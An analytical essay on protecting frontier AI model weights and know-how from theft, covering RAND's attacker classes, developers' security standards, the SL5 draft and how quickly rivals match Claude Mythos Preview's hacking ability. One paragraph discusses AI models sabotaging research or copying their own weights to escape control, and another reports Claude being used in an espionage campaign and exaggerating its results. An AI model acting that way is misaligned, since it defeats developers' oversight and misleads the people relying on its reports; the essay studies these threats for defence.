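An attacker who steals a model's weights can run an exact copy without account checks or monitoring, which forging a watermark or distilling the model doesn't allow. In 2024 RAND tried to judge who could steal weights. Some AI developers and security engineers have since adopted its attacker classes, so its judgements affect how heavily companies guard their models.

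### Five classes of attacker

RAND divides attacks into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
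| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the company |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of public research, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

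Each class has a *security level* of the same number. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attacks. RAND claims only that a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations.

An attacker's budget alone is a poor guide to its class. If OC3's "several months" means four, OC4 has 30 times as much working time as OC3 but only ten times the budget. OC4's budget comes to $100,000 per person per year, so it probably excludes much of what a state already pays for. State attackers also have legal cover and can intercept communications. A company with $10 million to spend can't buy either, so it wouldn't belong in OC4.

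The classes describe operations rather than organisations. The leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. An intelligence agency could therefore be an OC4 attacker this year and an OC5 attacker next year, if its government makes obtaining a particular model a top priority.

### Scoring 38 routes to the weights

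RAND listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, from deceiving an employee to a military takeover of the building. It included a route if someone had used it in the real world, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts described unpublicized cases. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and six for government national security bodies. The others were specialists in information security, AI or insider threats.

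The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. RAND therefore describes the results as the centre of expert opinion rather than true averages. If nobody challenged a score, the experts may have widely agreed with it, or few of them may have known the subject.

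These are some of the scores that RAND published:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees ("social engineering") | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
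| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, meaning widely available measures such as two-factor authentication. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. A score of 5 for deceiving employees therefore doesn't mean that a criminal gang could easily steal a frontier model. For example, if a theft took four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only about 41% of the time, although an attacker who fails at one step may be able to try another route.

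The OC3 scores also combine the strengths of very different attackers, because RAND scored each route for whichever member of the class would be best at it. A disgruntled researcher may have access to the weights but not know how to find an unknown software flaw, while a criminal gang may know how to find one but lack access. RAND put them in one class because defending against either costs about the same, even though some of the measures differ.

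The low scores for model extraction fit the experiments of the time, which had recovered only one layer of a commercial language model. The scores for distillation look low given the campaigns that Anthropic and US agencies alleged in 2026. The experts may have had a near-perfect copy in mind, or their judgement may have become outdated once reasoning models provided better teachers for distillation.

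RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong in each security level. Defences against a given route start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so protection against it starts at SL3. A company can therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

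### Where the scores are least reliable

The experts largely agreed about ordinary software attacks but disagreed much more about spying, break-ins and compromised suppliers, and about whether states have large stocks of unknown software flaws. Their opinions also varied more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. This is unsurprising, because evidence about states is mostly secret, unlike evidence about amateurs. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers who could do the most damage. On attacks specific to AI, the experts' main point of agreement was that nobody knew how feasible these attacks were.

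RAND gives several reasons why it may have underestimated the threat. Most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before the victim notices. Attack tools also become easier to get, and amateurs can already afford a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. RAND also assumes that the state attacker is foreign and acts in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government was willing to use force or legal pressure.

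Scores that assume an average victim may overstate the risk to a frontier developer, which probably has better security than an average technology company. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classes of attackers than for estimating the risk to any one company. They also date from 2024.

### A file too large to move quickly

One advantage for defenders is that the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time. If the file has size $S$ and data can leave at rate $r$, a thief needs

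$$t = \frac{S}{r}.$$

An attacker who can transfer 100 megabytes a second can steal a two-terabyte file in less than six hours. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years, by which time the model would probably have lost most of its value.

RAND's security levels place increasingly strict limits on copying the weights. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 gives fewer people access and lets them use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

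A company that sells access to its model can't set a very tight limit on outgoing data. As a rough example, a service that sends customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs four megabytes a second. A thief who managed to fill that channel with weights would have the whole two-terabyte file in about six days. A model that only the company's own researchers use can have a much lower limit.

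### What developers have promised

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security goal as a high degree of protection against most attackers who try to steal the weights. The measures include limits on how fast data can leave, control over which programs run on employees' computers, and a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions. An earlier list of plans also included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

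The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack. Among insiders, it at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, just before activating ASL-3, Anthropic widened that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its published revision history (Anthropic, 2026).

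ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who could well count as sophisticated. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it removed one of the standard's harder requirements.

The strongest groups were left out because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons laboratories, since ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with basic scientific training from getting help with weapons. It is less convincing if the state wants the model for something else, such as military planning or commercial use. A state could also lose control of its stolen copy, and the people ASL-3 was meant to stop could then get it.

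In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy completely. Anthropic explains that the original made conditional promises: if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic made the change partly because it might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone. RAND had concluded that strong protection against the most capable states wasn't yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy is more realistic, but outsiders can hold the company to a goal it sets for itself less easily than to a fixed condition.

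The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the kinds of security controls that its more dangerous models need but does not tie them to RAND's classes.

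### Why SL5 takes years

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, thinks automated AI research calls for SL5, one level higher than Google's recommendation. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its research. Such a company would get much of its model's value from using it internally, so it could accept far more isolation than one that mainly serves customers.

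The draft puts all work on protected models on a network with no outside connection. The systems that use the weights directly sit in smaller "weight enclaves" within it, each in a single building, and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on an encrypted disk. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day for some kinds of training.

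The buildings need shielding because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy could record from outside. The AI chips need to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on that computer's main processor for protection, and the security claims for commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. Changing a chip's design takes years, so developers have to request changes while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

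The task force therefore started with the work that takes longest, and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to be able to prepare the buildings, hardware and staff, then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a related design for running trained models in purpose-built SL5 facilities, where some connections physically allow data to travel only one way.

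In Mosca's terms, the replacement time $y$ is two or three years from the date of the draft. The time $z$ until someone can defeat present security may already be zero for OC5 attackers. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice doesn't reach SL5, and that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. If so, the weights of 2026 are safe from the strongest states mainly because those states haven't made stealing them a top priority, or are still trying. Governments can change their priorities much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

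The draft also leaves some questions open. Private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can, so they may need government help with vetting. Nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious content hidden in training data. Any long-distance connection between sites may be vulnerable to a determined state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to following it.

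### Secrets that fit in a sentence

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Someone who steals these insights has a better chance of building a model independently, but doesn't get a finished one. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop someone who can remember the insights.

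From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival would need about $2^{24/8} = 8$ times as much computing to match a developer that had kept two years of progress secret. Researchers published much of the progress made in this period, so a real lead would usually be smaller.

A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to someone with enough data, chips and skilled staff to train a model. It can improve every model they build later, but it may lose its value within weeks if others discover it independently.

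Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, including six they added specifically for stealing insights. Former employees can take secrets to a new job, and outsiders can read a screen over someone's shoulder or get a researcher to reveal secrets in conversation at a conference. Workshop participants pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, mostly because they rely on the victim's carelessness.

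The evidence is thinner than for weights. Twenty experts, ten of them remote, took part in a workshop in May 2025, over a year before RAND published the results. They judged each route feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. The scores may therefore reflect how many experts thought an attack could work more than how likely it was to succeed.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second of five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, encryption separates the groups, so that a planted spy can learn only one group's secrets. The fifth level prohibits remote work on the most sensitive insights, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so these rules could slow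 their work. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered strict physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worthwhile.

A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. A developer with SL4 protection for its weights might therefore be right that a criminal gang can't steal its model, even though the gang could bribe an engineer to learn how to build a similar one.

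### Can a small budget now buy a larger operation?

RAND's 2026 work on insights keeps the 2024 definitions of the attacker classes unchanged, including their budgets. But an attacker can do more with the same budget if AI can do part of the work.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting login details that didn't work.

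Anthropic could see the requests to Claude directly, so the evidence that attackers automated much of their work is fairly strong, though the percentage is the company's own estimate. Anthropic was also confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but outsiders can't check the evidence. If the attribution is right, the attackers already had the kind of support that defines OC4. In that case, the campaign shows that a capable group can save labour. It would still be an inference, though a reasonable one to test, that a lone professional can do the work of a criminal syndicate.

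An OC3 group of ten people working for four months puts in 40 person-months. If AI does 80% of the work, eight person-months remain, and if it does 90%, four remain. An OC2 attacker has only about one. This calculation treats all work as equally difficult, but the part left to the attacker is probably the hardest. It also leaves out the cost of the AI and the attack infrastructure that an OC3 group already has.

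The answer also depends on the route of attack. RAND's score for finding and using an unknown software flaw rises from 2 for OC2 to 4 for OC3. The difference is mostly skill and time, which AI could plausibly supply. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4, but bribery takes money and someone willing to meet an employee. An attacker with an OC2 budget may therefore soon be able to carry out some software attacks at the OC3 level, if they can't already, while the other routes hardly change. The campaign doesn't show whether this is true, because the attackers weren't working with an OC2 budget. Controlled tests, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, are better evidence of what AI adds.

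AI could also become an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show employees secrets from projects they aren't supposed to see. Thiergart and colleagues consider models that try to sabotage research or copy their own weights to another computer. Such a model would have excellent access but no budget or staff, so it doesn't fit any of the five classes well. Many defences against states would also help against it, but the first draft of the SL5 standard has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

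### Known leaks and thefts

The known leaks of model weights required far less than a state operation. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so the security of their own servers made little difference. These leaks are good evidence that sharing weights is risky, but weak evidence about how hard it is to steal them from a company that doesn't share them.

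The best-known insider case involves know-how rather than weights. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he copied information into a notes app on his work laptop and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. If the indictment is accurate, he needed legitimate access and patience but very little money. A limit on outgoing data designed to protect terabytes of weights would hardly have slowed him.

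As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state could run stolen weights on its own computers without the developer noticing. A theft in 2025 might not become public until 2028, if ever.

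## Claude Mythos Preview and the time competitors need to catch up

A developer can lose its lead even if nobody steals its model's weights, because competitors can train equally capable models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the time before that happened. It gave selected defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from everyone else.

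According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their job was to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model that could find the same ones. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and had no plans to make the model generally available.

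### How long Anthropic expected to have

In April, Anthropic said only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On 2 June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, it said it expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

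OpenAI gave no such period when it withheld GPT-2, so this judgement is easier to check. It is still somewhat vague, because Anthropic didn't define "Mythos-class" and "many" companies could mean five or 20.

Others gave different estimates. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicted that other countries would have similar models "within a year or two", according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security specialist. These forecasts could all be right, because Anthropic was talking about AI companies in general, Stamos about models anyone can download, and Ball about countries.

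### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to take over all of it, which requires 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Most models get ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

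Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it twice in ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May AISI was reporting three completed attempts for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

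In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Results published | Completed attacks | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
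| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight release planned) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

A direct competitor caught up with the original Mythos Preview on this test within weeks. By July, four closed models had completed the attack.

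Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of success on each attempt, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still occur about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, although its single completed attack makes it look closer to Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind by this measure.

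The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones. It has no staff watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic worried most about the skill of finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks, which the simulation doesn't test. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers turning flaws into attacks. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' programs, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. The most serious outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the victim's computer.

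*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome for 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 for one or two. OpenAI was still far behind on this benchmark, although the simulated network alone would have suggested that it had caught up in April. In July, Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome for any of the flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

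OpenAI seems to have closed much of this gap by August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model, it said the model trailed only GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on ExploitBench. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) calls its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

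So at least one competitor probably reached the level of Mythos Preview in less than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast. This is consistent with the forecast, which was about many companies. But it means that Anthropic's restrictions alone controlled access to this ability for a few months at most. After that, access also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

### Whether small models could already do it

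Some critics thought the restrictions were pointless from the start. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported testing small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, whereas Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview.

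But Fort gave each model the function that contained the flaw and explained how it fitted into the rest of the system. He acknowledged that this didn't test whether the models could search a whole program. For the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, he also named the calculation that needed checking. Even with that hint, only one model worked out the complete problem, and one other got partway.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a program's source code and, in effect, told it to find a security flaw, which is a much harder task. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test closer to this one, which the security company Semgrep ran on other models using two flaws. For each flaw, Semgrep gave the models the right file and a set of tools but didn't say where in the file the flaw was. None of the models correctly identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed out the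 function containing the flaw.

A reader of Fort's article found that one of the small models still reported a flaw when given the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three reported a flaw in it every time. A program that called all code flawed would have done just as well on the original, but it would be useless in a project with 10,000 functions and one real flaw, because it would flag every function.

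Fort replies that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because software can divide a large program into small pieces, have a cheap model examine each one, and filter out the mistakes. His company, AISLE, later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with such a system, but it has not claimed to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells this kind of system, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

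Results from real software are mixed. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it, though many other tools had already examined cURL thoroughly. In April the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them. The Firefox result and Semgrep's test together are fairly strong evidence that the model gave defenders a capability they couldn't easily get elsewhere, at least in April.

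### How to measure a lag

Open-weight models matter more than closed ones for how long the protection lasts, because nobody can withdraw them or monitor who uses them. Researchers therefore measure how far they trail closed models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula. If developers release an open-weight model on date $D$, and $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or better score, then

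$$\text{lag} = D - T.$$

GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag was four months.

*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Both figures are for general ability, measured with an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as a difference of eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month increase is small and could come from the timing of a few releases.

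For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the upper one from simulated attacks such as The Last Ones. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

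This lag corresponds to a moderate difference in ability. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, since $2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8$, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. The estimate is uncertain, partly because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

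The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from public tests and private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. The lag was almost twice as long on the private tests. If Epoch AI's four-month figure understates the lag by the same factor, the real lag is almost eight months. However, the private results may exaggerate the lag, because some testers run open-weight models through outside companies that may serve them badly.

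A lag also poorly predicts when open-weight models will match a particular closed one. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before Mythos Preview, and said it couldn't predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the more recent jump in ability. If they needed ten months to match Mythos Preview, for example, no open-weight model would reach its level until February 2027, and a lag measured in July 2026 would have been little help in predicting that.

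By Epoch AI's measure, Z.ai had not matched Claude Mythos Preview by August. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and a lag of six to seven months would put that model level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported a more favorable result on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader index is probably a better guide, because Z.ai ran this comparison itself on a single public test.

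### When the weights become public

An open-weight model is evidence only of what rich companies can build until its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July showed that a company with a large research staff and many chips could build such a model, but it didn't give criminals the weights. Moonshot planned to publish them by 27 July, which would let anyone with suitable hardware run an exact copy, including people who couldn't have trained even a much weaker model.

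Judgements about the capabilities of well-funded developers and of criminals with little money can therefore become outdated less than two weeks apart. Testers at AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 attempted everything they asked, despite Moonshot's safeguards. Even when an open-weight model refuses harmful requests, someone who has the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

Running an open-weight model is cheap. At developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI. The weakest of RAND's attacker classes has a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for 21 attempts with GLM-5.2. Neither of the two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed The Last Ones. But an attacker with a better open-weight model would face costs on a similar scale for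 each attempt and would not need to pay for training.

Attackers who want to hide an attack from a hosting company may have to wait longer, because they have to run the model on their own machines and the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models released a year or less before them. If that pattern held for hacking, someone could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027.

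Developers of open-weight models can delay publication too. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, and held back the weights while it finished its safety work. Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by October, so the delay probably lasted two months or less.

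### The price of training an equal model

If nobody published a comparable model, attackers would have to train their own. Let $C$ be what that costs today, $B$ an attacker's budget, and $f$ the factor by which the cost falls each year. After $t$ years the cost is $C/f^t$. Setting this equal to $B$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}.$$

Cryptographers used the same calculation for DES, with a different rate. An attacker with $1 million can afford to train a model that originally cost $100 million once the cost has fallen by a factor of 100.

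| Yearly fall in cost, $f$ | Years until $100 million becomes $1 million | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 | Chip prices halving every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996 |
| 3 | 4.2 | Better training methods from 2012 to 2023 |
| 6 | 2.6 | A rival who catches up in seven months at about a third of the cost |
| 16 | 1.7 | A rival who catches up in seven months at about a fifth of the cost |
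| 60 | 1.1 | A rival who catches up in seven months at about an eleventh of the cost |

The rate of 3 has the best support. RAND's work on secret training methods cites evidence that the computing needed for language models halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and the price of reproducing GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If chip prices were also still halving every 18 months, the combined rate would be about 4.5, and the attacker would wait three years.

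The rates of 6, 16 and 60 are more speculative. To calculate them, we can turn the formula round and ask what rate would explain a lag that somebody has measured:

$$f = (C/B)^{1/t}.$$

Seven months is AISI's upper estimate of the lag in hacking ability, but the budgets are hypothetical, because outsiders don't know exactly what the Chinese companies spend. With a lag of four months, the rates would be much higher. If a rival caught up that quickly at a tenth of the cost, the cost would be falling by a factor of 1,000 a year, which nobody should expect to continue for several years.

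Such rates are high because a follower can save money in ways that the leader couldn't. The leader has shown that the goal is achievable and often which approach works, and the follower may train on the leader's answers. These savings are available only once and depend on having a recent leader to follow, so it would be a mistake to apply a factor of 60 year after year. For a lone attacker who can't organise a large distillation campaign, a factor of 3 to 6 seems more sensible.

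The formula leaves out several things, some of which would lengthen the wait and others shorten it. It includes the cost of the final training run but not researchers' salaries, failed experiments or data collection. An attacker with exactly $1 million would have nothing left for these, so the real wait could be longer. The rate may also change if the companies that discover better methods stop publishing them.

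Other omitted factors would shorten the wait. An attacker can start from a capable open-weight model if one already exists. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills. Suppose post-training costs a tenth as much as training the whole model. The attacker then has to wait for the cost to fall from $10 million to $1 million, which takes 2.1 years at $f = 3$ instead of 4.2.

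The training-cost calculation's most important omission is that developers may publish their models. If a company releases the weights of an equally capable model after eight months, the attacker waits eight months, whatever the formula gives. The calculation is therefore best seen as an estimate of the longest the protection could last if every capable developer refused to publish. Z.ai and Moonshot both publish models within months of the best closed ones, so few attackers will ever need to train their own.

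### Leaders gain from cheaper training too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that as training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, but everyone who was already training models can train a better one for the same money. The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and can stay ahead even as older abilities spread.

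The cost formula supports this. If a leader keeps spending $100 million a year and a follower $1 million, then at $f = 3$ the follower will always be 4.2 years behind. In 2030, for example, the follower will have what the leader had in late 2025. The gap widens if the leader's budget grows.

Whether this helps depends on what people are worried about. It is good news for a leading company that wants to sell the best model, because what matters to that company is its position relative to competitors. It may also help defenders who use the newest model to find flaws before attackers with older ones do. But it doesn't protect a hospital that runs outdated software. An attacker with a model as capable as Mythos Preview can attack that hospital equally well in 2028, however much better the leading models are by then. The leaders' advantage protects such targets only if it produces defences that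 they install.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. The restrictions rest partly on the assumption that Chinese companies can't train equally capable models without these chips, or at least not as soon.

In the formula, a shortage of chips raises the price of computing. If a company has to pay $k$ times as much for the same training run, its wait grows by $\ln k / \ln f$ years. Paying twice as much adds about seven and a half months at $f = 3$, four and a half at $f = 6$ and two at $f = 60$. Unless the controls made chips impossible to get at any price, they would therefore delay a company less when training methods improve faster.

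The remaining gap in hacking ability is evidence that the assumption still holds to some extent. GLM-5.2 "rocked the internet" in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), because it seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks by itself. But CAISI tested its hacking ability and found it less capable than Opus 4.8 and significantly behind the strongest closed American models. A month later, Kimi K3 failed to reach the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, which also suggests a gap.

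Other evidence suggests that chips matter less than supporters of the controls hoped. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for how a model as small as GLM-5.3 can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. A company that can improve a model this much through post-training has less need for a huge new training run. But post-training can take a lot of computing, so GLM-5.3's performance doesn't prove that Z.ai managed with few chips.

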